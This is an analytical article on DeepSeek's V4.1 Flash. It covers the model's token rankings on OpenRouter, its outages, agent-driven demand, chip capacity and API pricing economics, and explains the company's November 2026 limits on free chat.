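A developer can use hundreds of models from about 70 providers through one OpenRouter account, according to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, which is based on a talk by OpenRouter co-founder Chris Clark. The developer can switch from an OpenAI model to a DeepSeek model by changing the model's name in the request. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, according to research firm Sacra's estimate of its business, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026).

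When several companies host the same open-weight model, OpenRouter also chooses between them. A customer can ask for the cheapest host, the fastest, or a balance of the two. If a host returns an error, OpenRouter tries another.

On 23 November, OpenRouter's page for V4.1 Flash listed 29 hosts for the original September version. They included Google, Alibaba and Baidu, and smaller companies such as Together and Fireworks. DeepSeek was not among them. The price of a million tokens of new input ranged from 0.6 cents at Relace to 45 cents for faster service elsewhere.

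OpenRouter lists the October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, as a separate model and names DeepSeek as its host. This entry ranked first, so DeepSeek probably ran much of that traffic on its own chips. But OpenRouter's listed price for the update was also 0.6 cents, a twenty-fifth of DeepSeek's own off-peak price, which suggests that at least one other company was hosting it too. The weekly ranking does not show how a model's tokens are divided among its hosts.

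### How OpenRouter counts tokens

For its weekly ranking, OpenRouter adds up each model's input and output tokens over seven days. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* explains that the total leaves out requests that customers keep private. The seven days end with the last complete day, so journalists who check a day apart may report different figures for the same week.

OpenRouter counts input and output tokens equally. If a program sends a 50,000-token contract and gets back a 500-token summary, the model's total rises by 50,500 tokens, of which the model wrote about 1%. OpenRouter also counts cached input in full. If the program sends the contract again with a second question, the 50,000 tokens count again, even if the host bills them at the much lower cached price.

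OpenRouter also ranks each version of a model separately, which can change who comes first. In the week to 6 September, a preview of Hy4, from the Chinese internet company Tencent, led with 14.7 trillion tokens. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash came fourth and fifth, although together they had 17.6 trillion. Free versions are ranked separately too, and the free version of MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, came sixth that week with 5 trillion.

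Each provider uses its own program, called a tokenizer, to cut text into tokens, so the same paragraph might be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, a guide to its data, therefore warns against comparing different providers' tokens directly.

### From 15.8 trillion tokens to 100 trillion

V4.1 Flash processed 15.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 14 September, its first full week. The updated version processed 59.2 trillion in the week of 9 to 15 November, about 3.75 times as many. 冀 described this as growth of nearly three times, which is correct because the increase was about 2.75 times the September figure, but "nearly tripled" would be wrong.

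The comparison also leaves out the original version of V4.1 Flash. The model had one entry in September and two by November, and the original version still processed 15.5 trillion tokens in the record week. Together the two entries processed 74.7 trillion, or 4.7 times the September figure.

Some of the update's rise came from customers changing versions. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported 41 trillion tokens for the original version in the week of 5 to 11 October. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the update first in the week to 25 October, just after its release, with 33.6 trillion. Developers could switch to the update without changing their code (DoNews, *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*). The versions' combined total is a better measure of the growth.

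| Week ending | Original V4.1 Flash | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Both versions | All models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September | 15.8 | – | 15.8 | – |
| 11 October | 41 | – | 41 | 172 |
| 25 October | 18.0 | 33.6 | 51.6 | 188 |
| 1 November | 14.9 | 48.1 | 63.0 | 194 |
| 15 November | 15.5 | 59.2 | 74.7 | 211 |
| 22 November | 15.4 | 65 | 80.4 | 210 |
| 29 November | 13.5 | 100 | 113.5 | 252 |

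*Trillions of tokens per week.*

Traffic changed little in the record week. The update's traffic grew by 5.7%, but the original version's fell by 12%, so the two together grew by about 1.5%. OpenRouter's total traffic rose by 0.5%. A sudden jump in OpenRouter traffic therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek introduced its limits that weekend.

DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十* gives the rest of that week's ranking. Tencent's Hy4 was second with 18.1 trillion tokens, and the original V4.1 Flash was third. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was fourth with 11.9 trillion. The highest-ranked American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, was fifth with 7.85 trillion. V4.1-Flash-1017 accounted for 28% of all tokens on OpenRouter, the largest share DoNews had recorded for one model.

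Two weeks later the lead was much wider. On 3 December, *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's model had processed 100 trillion tokens in a week and ranked first for the sixth week running. *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (金融界, 2026) gives the same numbers, dates the week to 23–29 November, and puts Tencent's Hy4 flash second with 26.6 trillion.

金融界 labels its text as AI-generated, and the two reports may share a source, so their agreement is weak confirmation, but the sequence is right. One version or another of V4.1 Flash had led for two weeks before the update first led in the week to 25 October, and the week to 29 November was the update's sixth in first place.

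The size of the jump is harder to check. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the update at 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. A rise from 65 to 100 trillion would account for 35 of the 42 trillion tokens that OpenRouter gained overall. The reports also differ on Hy4 flash. Yicai Global reported 10.2 trillion tokens for the earlier week, while the growth rate in 金融界's report implies 18.1 trillion. DeepSeek's lead is too large for these differences to affect its rank, but they make the exact weekly growth rates less reliable.

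### Agents and repeated text

Most of OpenRouter's traffic comes from agents. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that API keys that OpenRouter classed as agentic used 76% of October's 790 trillion tokens. A year earlier, their share was 8%.

Other reports put the share at around 80%. 中财网's *中国AI模型份额暴增至61.5% Agent需求成新引擎* (2026) cites figures from August in which agent and programming apps made up 19% of the apps on OpenRouter but used 81.2% of the tokens. That category may include programming tools in which a person types each request. In the same month, the venture capital firm a16z found from OpenRouter's data that agents used nearly five times as many tokens as people, which works out at about 83%. Agents' use was growing quickly, yet the latest figure is the lowest, so the differences probably come from how each source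 defines an agent.

These shares cover all models, but V4.1 Flash seems to fit the pattern. The five apps that send it the most traffic on OpenRouter are all agents. Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant that keeps running and remembers earlier sessions, sends more than twice as much as Claude Code, a programming agent, which is second. DeepSeek's own Harness is fourth.

Resending the context at every step quickly raises the token count. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and program files, and each of its 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens. OpenRouter counts the full context each time, so the input comes to about 2.2 million tokens. Only 69,000 of those are new, and the other 97% are repeats. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, this input costs about 1.7 cents, compared with 33 cents if DeepSeek had to process every token afresh.

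Real traffic looks similar. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens in the a16z analysis were cached input. According to 大G看科技, DeepSeek disclosed in December that 97.2% of the input it received repeated earlier text, though the accompanying data covered only two hours. If that share applied to the record week on OpenRouter, only about 1.7 trillion of the 59.2 trillion tokens would have been new text, or about 9 trillion at a16z's 85%.

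The token count is therefore a poor guide to revenue. If all 59.2 trillion tokens had been new input, they would have cost $8.9 million at DeepSeek's off-peak price. With 97.2% of them cached, they would have cost about $420,000. Output and busy-hour prices would raise both sums, and other hosts charge different rates.

V4.1 Flash's share of spending on OpenRouter is almost certainly much smaller than its share of tokens, because customers pay far more per token for many other models. In July 2026, OpenRouter processed about 250 trillion tokens a month, and Sacra estimated its revenue at $140 million a year. With a fee of 5%, customers would have paid around 90 cents per million tokens on average, six times DeepSeek's off-peak price for new input. According to Yicai Global, Chinese models in general lead in traffic but face strong foreign competition when customers pay for high-value tasks.

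A high token count also does not mean that a model is good. *LLM Rankings* warns that its totals do not measure accuracy, reasoning or the number of users. A model may even rank higher because it needs more tokens for the same work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of agents that write programs, found that two models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. Token use could differ by a factor of 30 between runs of the same task, and using more tokens did not make the answers more accurate. The October update needs fewer tokens per task, which by itself would have lowered its count.

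The study also found that agentic programming tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chats about code. At that ratio, one developer who gives an agent a single task could add as much to the ranking as a thousand people who each ask one question.

### The traffic OpenRouter never sees

OpenRouter's ranking counts only the requests that pass through OpenRouter. It excludes direct calls to DeepSeek's API and requests to copies of its models that organisations run themselves. It also excludes users of DeepSeek's free app, the people affected by the November limits.

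OpenRouter's ranking misses a very large amount of traffic. 华尔街见闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一* reported that V4 Flash led the ranking in the week to 2 August with 7.22 trillion tokens. On 1 August alone, the model processed 8 trillion tokens through OpenCode, a programming agent, which was more than it processed through OpenRouter that whole week, though free trials accounted for 5 trillion of OpenCode's total.

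Headlines that call DeepSeek first in the world are referring to its rank among OpenRouter's customers. Clark estimated in June that OpenRouter's traffic, then 28 trillion tokens a week, was roughly 1% of the world's inference. The large American companies mostly serve their customers directly. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) puts Google's total for May 2026 at 3.2 quadrillion tokens, or about 103 trillion a day. Google thus processed slightly more in a day than V4.1-Flash-1017 did on OpenRouter in its best week. OpenAI handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its API alone, or about 150 trillion a week.

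OpenRouter is also a small part of DeepSeek's business. In October DeepSeek gave a figure of 155 trillion tokens a day, which ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026) describes as the load on one cluster, a group of linked machines. The 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter average about 8.5 trillion a day, about 5% of that figure.

The true share is probably lower, because DeepSeek may have other clusters and other hosts may have served some of the OpenRouter traffic. It would be higher only if 155 trillion was the cluster's maximum capacity rather than its usual load.

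DeepSeek's computing power may well have fallen behind demand, as 冀 concluded from the growth on OpenRouter, but the ranking is weak evidence for this. OpenRouter's traffic could have doubled or stopped without greatly changing the load on DeepSeek's machines.

### Why the lead still means something

Even so, developers on OpenRouter chose DeepSeek's model over plenty of alternatives. Changing models takes one line of code, so a customer unhappy with the answers or the price can leave the same day. V4.1 Flash still kept first place for eight weeks, and its traffic nearly tripled between early October and the end of November.

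Users also paid for V4.1 Flash, while other models on OpenRouter have lost much of their traffic as soon as they stopped being free. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.23 trillion in the next. By mid-November it was down to 3.38 trillion. Meta's Muse Ember was heavily used while it was free and anonymous, but it didn't reach the top 20 in its first week as a paid model. V4.1 Flash is cheap, but a company whose agents send it billions of tokens still has a reason to check whether the work is good.

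A low price doesn't explain the lead by itself either. Meta released Muse Ember at 10 cents per million tokens of new input and 50 cents per million tokens of output, both less than DeepSeek charged. OpenRouter's customers could also use several free models, and Nvidia's most popular free model handled 3.19 trillion tokens in the record week, about a twentieth of V4.1-Flash-1017's total.

Some of these customers are outside China. Clark said in June that half of OpenRouter's volume came from the United States. That figure covers all models, but Chinese models process most of the tokens, so many American developers must be using them.

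It is less clear how many separate decisions produced the total. Hermes Agent used 13 trillion tokens across all models in the record week, about 6% of everything on OpenRouter. If the makers of such an app recommend a different model, trillions of tokens could move to it. Apps can also lose users quickly. OpenClaw, another popular agent, processed 46% fewer tokens that week than the week before.

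## Why did demand outrun DeepSeek's computing power?

The most likely reason is that agents' use of DeepSeek's models grew faster than the company could add chips. DeepSeek has not published how many chips it has or how its total traffic has changed over time, so the evidence is indirect: frequent failures, the rise of office agents in China and reports about a new data centre.

### A year of failures

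DeepSeek had 57 outages or slowdowns in 2026 by mid-November, according to 21世纪经济报道, citing the company's status page. In the first half of the year, most were slow replies and occasional failed requests. The newspaper found that from October there were long failures across all services, and DeepSeek more often held back requests because of heavy load.

Other reports based on the same page give much lower numbers. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026) mentions at least 10 incidents between January and 15 October, while Caixin's *DeepSeek服务异常近5小时 9月以来故障频出* (2026) counts 13 from the start of September alone. 凤凰网科技 found seven in October. 冀 found at least five between 1 October and mid-November, which is consistent with seven. The reports probably differ on whether to include slowdowns, which made up most of Caixin's 13 incidents, while only four were partial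 outages.

IncidentHub's *Is DeepSeek Down?*, a tracker that copies the status page, lists a slowdown on 27 October and partial outages on 3 and 7 November. The chat service slowed down again shortly before 1 a.m. Beijing time on 15 November. That afternoon, users of the app began to report the new limits.

Failures seem to have become more frequent. *DeepSeek Outage History*, from another tracker, IsDown, lists 26 outages in the year to May 2026, or about two a month, while Caixin's figure works out to two a week. The two sources may count different things, so the true increase could be well below fourfold.

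Incidents continued after the limits took effect, but the recorded ones were short. IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) describes a three-minute slowdown of the API. The tracker's *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* covers a 14-minute failure of the developer platform, and its *DeepSeek problems on 3 December 2026* describes a six-minute slowdown of the chat. Three weeks is too short a period to conclude that the limits kept incidents short.

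### The failure of 15 October

The longest failure began at 8:11 on a Thursday morning, Beijing time, when DeepSeek's APIs and chat service slowed down or partly failed. At 9:06 DeepSeek reported that it had found the cause. Two minutes later the chat service stopped completely, and DeepSeek declared everything restored at 13:04. 21世纪经济报道 reported that the failure also interrupted service on OpenRouter and in two Tencent products, the chatbot Yuanbao and the office agent WorkBuddy.

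DeepSeek apologised the same day in a notice that 华尔街见闻 reproduced. It promised to prevent any repeat and gave API customers credit equal to everything they had spent from 8 to 14 October, a full week's spending for an outage of nearly five hours. Credits ranged from a few fen to more than 1,000 yuan (about $149), according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026).

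Three weeks later, on Saturday 7 November, the service failed again. 21世纪经济报道 calls this another large failure of the whole system, but DeepSeek classed it as a partial outage of the chat, the search service and both APIs, according to outages.live's *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable* (2026). People who tried to chat saw a notice that the server was busy. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Applies Fix After Nov. 7 Chat and API Service Disruption* (2026) reports that the chat and both APIs had failed in a similar way on 3 November.

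In its apology for the October failure, DeepSeek blamed a fault in its service system and said it was removing "single-point dependencies", meaning components whose failure brings down everything else. If every request has to pass through one login system, for example, a fault there stops both the chat and the API, however many GPUs are free. DeepSeek's explanation suggests that a shortage of computing power did not cause the failure, although some industry analysts told Yicai Global that it might have.

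A shortage alone usually makes a service slow or makes it turn some users away. It would not normally stop a chat service for almost four hours. A shortage and a fault can combine, because a system that is nearly full has little room to absorb a fault, and thousands of people pressing "retry" make it harder to restart. Even so, the 15 October outage is better evidence of a weakness in how DeepSeek built its system than of too few chips. The many slowdowns and the busy notice on 7 November fit a shortage better.

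### Why agents use so many tokens

21世纪经济报道 points to office agents as the source of the extra load, because they resend their context at every step of a task. The load probably did not come from the free app, whose audience had shrunk by a fifth in the year to June.

The newspaper cites Anthropic's measurements that a typical agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group of agents working together uses about 15 times as many. These figures are older than the article suggests, as Anthropic published them in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* on 13 June 2025, 17 months before DeepSeek's limits. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic describes the figures as typical of its own data.

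Anthropic was describing Research, a feature in which a lead agent divides a question among other agents, which search at the same time. One test question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A single agent searched for them one by one and failed, while the group found them all. But each agent in a group builds up and rereads its own context, which multiplies token use. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that the group used 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent, and attributes much of the improvement from such systems to the extra tokens. Companies therefore have a reason to keep paying for those tokens.

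The ratios of four and 15 are only a rough guide to DeepSeek's load in 2026. Anthropic measured them on models that are now several generations old. The ratio also depends heavily on the task, and the study discussed above found a ratio of about 1,000 for programming. Because most of an agent's input is cached, processing 15 times the tokens can take far less than 15 times the GPU time.

### WorkBuddy

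Tencent launched WorkBuddy in March 2026. It works with Tencent's document and meeting software, so an employee might ask it to read last week's meeting notes, find the tasks nobody has started and draft a reminder to each person responsible. It grew out of a developer-tools team that Tencent nearly disbanded during cost-cutting around 2022, according to Caixin's *腾讯为AI智能体打通多款产品 WorkBuddy的Token消耗超越元宝* (2026).

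WorkBuddy had 32.35 million monthly users in September, more than seven times as many as a quarter earlier. They used it 836 million times that month, or about 26 times each. 21世纪经济报道, which took these figures from QuestMobile, adds that WorkBuddy had handled 9 billion task requests by the end of October. WorkBuddy's token use had risen fiftyfold since shortly after the launch and had overtaken Yuanbao's, because Yuanbao mostly gives quick answers while WorkBuddy's tasks run for a long time.

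Tencent gave newer figures on 18 November, three days after the first reports of DeepSeek's limits. TMTPost's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上* reports more than 10 million daily users and 100 trillion tokens a day. That is around 10 million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could type or read. The daily total is about 12 times what V4.1-Flash-1017 averaged on OpenRouter in its record week.

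EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) reports that all of China used more than 500 trillion tokens a day by July, according to Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business. Four months later, WorkBuddy alone was using a fifth of that amount. A fast-growing rival, ByteDance's Doubao Work, had passed 8 million daily users, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). Shortly before the limits, ByteDance had announced that its office product would offer DeepSeek's models too.

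Only some of WorkBuddy's tokens go through a DeepSeek model. Customers can also choose Tencent's own models or others such as Kimi. Tang told 界面新闻 (Jiemian News) that this choice was a competitive advantage because many customers did not want to depend on one model. Tencent's totals are good evidence that demand for agents was growing very quickly in China, but because they don't show DeepSeek's share, they are much weaker evidence of how much of that demand reached DeepSeek.

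### Do cloud companies pass their overflow to DeepSeek?

Many of the tokens that DeepSeek's models process may run on copies hosted by competing cloud companies, but growth in that use could still add to the load on DeepSeek's own computers. According to 21世纪经济报道, cloud companies have limited capacity for their copies and, when it is full, often send the remaining requests to DeepSeek's API.

Overflow of this kind can grow much faster than demand. Suppose a cloud company can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,100, so it passes the extra 100 to DeepSeek. If demand rises by 10%, to 1,210, DeepSeek receives 210, more than twice as many as before. These requests would also arrive at the busiest times of day, when DeepSeek's own servers have the least spare capacity.

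The newspaper's evidence is that WorkBuddy and Yuanbao had large-scale failures during several of DeepSeek's outages. This suggests some of Tencent's requests depended on DeepSeek's servers, but the failures could have had other causes. WorkBuddy lets users connect it to DeepSeek's API themselves, and those users' requests would have failed even if Tencent's copies had spare capacity. People who could not open DeepSeek's app may also have switched to Tencent's products and overloaded them.

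The scale of those failures counts against the overflow theory. If Tencent sent only its excess requests to DeepSeek, most WorkBuddy users should have noticed little when DeepSeek failed. The article names no cloud company that passes on its overflow and gives no volumes, so this part of the explanation is conjecture. It is still commercially plausible, because DeepSeek's API is cheap and paying by the token for reserve capacity costs less than keeping idle GPUs.

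Only a large overflow could explain a lasting shortage. If a tenth of WorkBuddy's tokens went to DeepSeek, that would add 10 trillion a day, or about 6% of the 155 trillion that DeepSeek reported for one cluster in October. An extra 6% could cause serious problems during a busy hour but would make little difference at night.

Tencent was also spending heavily on its own computing capacity. DoNews' *WorkBuddy日活破千万，代价是腾讯变重了？* puts its capital spending at 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 52.8 billion in the second. On top of this, it made large advance payments for computing power, partly to run WorkBuddy. As that capacity arrives, Tencent should have less need to borrow DeepSeek's. Until then, DeepSeek has to look for chips in the same market as Tencent, which is far richer.

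### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

Rising demand causes a shortage only if a company can't add machines quickly enough. Liang had described this problem to investors in July, months before the limits. According to 冀, he said his team knew what it wanted to do and how to train its models, but a lack of computing power held it back.

The public evidence on DeepSeek's chips dates from early 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation after the A100. DeepSeek never confirmed the estimate. Two months later, the company published figures for one day of inference. Its app, website and API together processed about 776 billion tokens that day, using at most 278 machines with eight GPUs each, or about 2,200 GPUs.

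By October 2026, DeepSeek was processing 155 trillion tokens a day, 200 times as many as 20 months earlier. It did not need 200 times as many chips, because its newer models do less computing per token and a larger share of the input is cached. Even so, a stock of chips that looked ample in early 2025 might no longer have been enough.

DeepSeek's main known plan for more capacity is a data centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing. ServerNews, citing a Bloomberg report of 30 July, describes a one-gigawatt campus that DeepSeek would build for itself. A gigawatt can power several hundred thousand AI chips, including their cooling. Companies build in Ulanqab because land and electricity are cheap and the climate is cool, as Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) explains. The energy company Envision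 opened a data centre there on 6 August, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts.

People's Daily Online's *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026) reported on 1 September that DeepSeek was putting the 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) it had raised in June into the project. A gigawatt of AI computing, including chips, can cost several times that much. A campus of that size also takes a year or more to build, so DeepSeek's very probably wasn't serving users by mid-November. None of these reports describes it as open.

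DeepSeek completed a second, larger funding round in October, and 冀 reports that the market expected most of the money to go into computing infrastructure. But money alone would not have solved the shortage by November, because chips take time to order and install, and US export rules restrict which ones a Chinese company can buy.

### Did training take the chips?

DeepSeek also needs GPUs to develop its next models, so the computing left for chat depends partly on how it divides its chips. In its March 2025 account of its servers, the company said it used all its inference machines for users during the day and moved some to research and training at night, when fewer people were online.

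Training may have contributed to the shortage, because in November DeepSeek had not yet released V4.1 Pro, the planned successor to its flagship model, and the last months before a release can take a great deal of computing. DeepSeek has not disclosed how it divided its chips that month, so outsiders don't know what share went to training.

How long the limits last could help to show what caused the shortage. If DeepSeek relaxes them soon after it releases V4.1 Pro, without opening a new data centre, training was probably taking a large share of its computing power. If they last until Ulanqab or other new capacity comes into service, DeepSeek was more likely short of chips for its users all along.

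## Why might DeepSeek put paying customers first?

DeepSeek has a financial reason to move computing power from free users to paying ones, though it has not stated a policy of doing so. It calculates that a GPU running V4.1 Flash processes $38 worth of tokens an hour at off-peak API prices. An hour spent on free chat earns nothing, but DeepSeek loses revenue only if the GPU would otherwise have been doing paid work.

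### What API customers pay

On 10 September, DeepSeek told API customers that V4.1 Flash would cost 0.02 yuan per million tokens for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output in off-peak hours, and twice as much in peak hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, noted that the October update did not change these prices.

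An early September version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday. These make up 35 of the 168 hours in a week.

| Model and period | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, at launch in April | 0.028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| V4 Flash, just before 16 August | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| V4 Flash, from 16 August, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
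| V4 Flash, from 16 August, peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| V4.1 Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| V4.1 Flash, from 10 September, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

*US dollars per million tokens.*

At launch, V4 Pro cost about twelve times as much as V4 Flash for new input and output, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*. By August DeepSeek had cut those V4 Pro prices by three quarters and the price of cached input on V4 Flash by nine tenths.

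DeepSeek then raised its prices. Zieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* quotes a notice in which the company warned customers that it would soon charge double in peak hours. When the change came on 16 August, DeepSeek raised off-peak prices too. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported that the price of a million output tokens from V4 Flash would rise from $0.28 to $1.32 in peak hours, nearly five times as much.

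差评 explained the peak price as a way to move requests to evenings and weekends, and DeepSeek said in September that it was meant to balance demand. A company that summarises each day's customer calls, for example, can run the job at 8 p.m. for half the price. Balancing demand does not explain why the off-peak price of output also more than doubled. DeepSeek may have wanted less traffic at all hours, or more money.

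DeepSeek cut prices again with V4.1 Flash and said it was passing on the savings from the cheaper model. The blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* puts the cuts at 57% for cached input, 32% for new input and 9% for output. This order is consistent with the redesign, which mainly shrank the cache and reduced the work of processing input. Off-peak input now costs almost the same as before August, but output still costs more than twice as much as it did then.

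### What a million tokens bring in

If 97.2% of the input is cached, the share that 大G看科技 reported, a million input tokens bring in the following in off-peak hours:

- cached: 972,000 tokens at 0.02 yuan per million = 0.0194 yuan
- new: 28,000 tokens at 1 yuan per million = 0.0280 yuan

The total is 0.047 yuan, or about 0.7 US cents. The new text is 2.8% of the input but accounts for 59% of the revenue.

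大G看科技 applies this split to all the revenue from a chip, but the split leaves out revenue from output. An agent might write about 10,000 tokens for every million it reads. At 4 yuan per million output tokens, that adds 0.04 yuan, for a total of 0.087 yuan. Output then accounts for 46% of the revenue, new input for 32% and cached input for 22%.

大G看科技 argues that the low price of cached input isn't a subsidy, because cached input raises what a chip earns per hour. Suppose a chip can process 100 million new tokens an hour, which earns 100 yuan. If only 2.8% of the input is new, the same processing serves requests with about 3.6 billion input tokens. The cached tokens add 69 yuan, even at a fiftieth of the full price. This assumes that loading stored results takes no GPU time. In practice it takes a little, along with a lot of storage.

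### The October figures

When DeepSeek released DeepInfer on 20 October, it put revenue at $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices, as Riley (2026) reported in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*. It gave this figure along with the 155 trillion tokens a day it reported for one cluster. On 1 December, DeepSeek gave a lower revenue figure for Huawei's Ascend chips, about 118 yuan per hour.

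The token count covers only V4.1 Flash and almost certainly includes cached input. DeepSeek did not say how many clusters or chips it has, so its total income can't be calculated from these figures, as 快科技's *DeepSeek把核心商业秘密也开源了* (2026) pointed out.

By a rough estimate, that one cluster has about 2,000 GPUs. If 97% of its tokens are cached input, 2% new input and 1% output, a million tokens cost about 1.2 cents off-peak, and 155 trillion come to about $1.8 million a day. At $38 an hour, each GPU accounts for $912 of that. With 2% output, the estimate rises to about 3,000 GPUs.

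The $38 is a theoretical amount, calculated from token volumes and list prices, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*. DeepSeek did not disclose what share of the traffic was paid. If the calculation includes tokens from the free app, the company received less than $38.

DeepSeek also counted free use in its account of one day of inference in early 2025, when it valued all the tokens at the API prices of its R1 model. This gave a theoretical revenue of $562,027, or about $13 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek added that its real revenue was much lower, partly because the app and website were free. Theoretical revenue per GPU-hour has since roughly tripled, though the GPUs are probably newer.

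DeepSeek also has to pay its costs out of this revenue. 龙's *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* lists hardware wear, energy, networks, cache storage and operations among them. The article also reports an estimate by Zephyr, a technology investment researcher, that DeepSeek keeps between 84% and 96% of inference revenue as gross margin. Zephyr calculated this by subtracting a GPU cost of $1.50 to $6 an hour from the $38.

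The upper end of that range is doubtful because the lowest rents are for older GPUs such as Nvidia's H100, and Riley notes that DeepInfer doesn't support that generation. The estimate also assumes that customers pay for every token, and it leaves out the cost of research and training. Still, $38 is so far above the likely cost of a GPU-hour that paid inference is probably very profitable when the machines are busy.

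### What an hour of free chat costs

The opportunity cost of an hour of GPU time is the value of the best alternative use of that hour.

At 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, office agents may be sending more requests than DeepSeek can handle. Because peak prices are double, DeepSeek gives up about $76 of paid work for each GPU it uses for free chat during that hour. At 4 a.m. on Sunday, there may be no paid requests waiting. Free chat would then cost little more than the electricity, probably well under a dollar per GPU per hour.

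Even at night, though, DeepSeek may want its GPUs for research and training. Serving free users then could delay its next model, which matters because DeepSeek's founder puts long-term research ahead of revenue.

DeepSeek also doesn't always lose income when its GPUs are full, because a customer whose request waits two seconds still pays for it. It loses money when requests fail, or when customers tire of waiting and switch to another company's copy of the same model. It may also have to compensate paying customers for failures, as it did with credits for API customers after the October outage, but it owes free users no such compensation.

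The argument also holds only if free and paid requests use the same machines, or machines that DeepSeek can reassign, which seems to be the case. The early 2025 figures covered the app, the website and the API together, and 华尔街见闻 reports that DeepSeek's October documents describe one serving system for both agent and chatbot traffic.

Those documents also help explain the limit on old conversations. DeepSeek said it kept the main part of the KV cache for three days for agent traffic and seven days for chatbot traffic. Users saw the same two cut-offs, 72 hours and seven days, in the notices. DeepSeek therefore probably closed long conversations at about the time it no longer had their stored results. It is still unclear why some chat users got the shorter period.

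Once those results are gone, rereading a conversation costs fifty times as much at API prices. Closing old conversations therefore stopped some of the free requests that took the most computing from DeepSeek's other work.

### Were the chips full in November?

The notices, and the heavy load that 21世纪经济报道 reported from October, suggest that DeepSeek's chips were all in use at least some of the time. The peak price also suggests this, since a company with idle chips on weekday afternoons would have little reason to charge double then.

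The timing of the limits is harder to explain. Users first reported them on a Sunday afternoon, which is off-peak on DeepSeek's own schedule, and none of the reports mentions the limits being lifted at night or at weekends. If DeepSeek had wanted only to protect paying customers in busy hours, it could have restricted free chat just for those 35 hours a week.

The machines may have been full at weekends too, in which case free chat was displacing paid work. That would fit the chat slowdown early that Sunday, although a fault could also have caused it. Or DeepSeek may have needed the quieter hours for training, in which case free chat was displacing research. It may also have preferred a simple rule to one that changed during the day. We can't tell from the notices or the status page which explanation is right.

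It is also unclear how much computing power the limits freed. If each of the app's roughly 130 million monthly users had one exchange a day like the one 潮新闻 tested, which cost two fen, their daily use would be worth about 2.6 million yuan ($385,000) at API prices. That is about a fifth of the estimated daily revenue of the 155-trillion-token cluster. Actual use could be much higher or lower, because many people open the app only occasionally and a few send a hundred messages a day. But the limits removed only part of the free use, so they probably eased the shortage without ending it.

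### Why not charge for the app?

A paid membership would change who gets to use DeepSeek's existing GPUs, even though it would not add any in November. A novelist who would gladly pay to finish a book could continue a conversation, while someone who was just passing the time might stop.

Heavy users would also be less of a problem for DeepSeek than for Anthropic. With the token mix assumed above, the 11 billion tokens one Anthropic subscriber used would cost about $130 at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, not $35,000.

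People who only chat use far less. A hundred more messages in the novelist's conversation, with replies of 1,000 tokens each, would cost less than one yuan off-peak, as long as the cache lasted. A cheap, capped monthly plan could cover a lot of role-playing if subscribers couldn't connect the app to their own programs.

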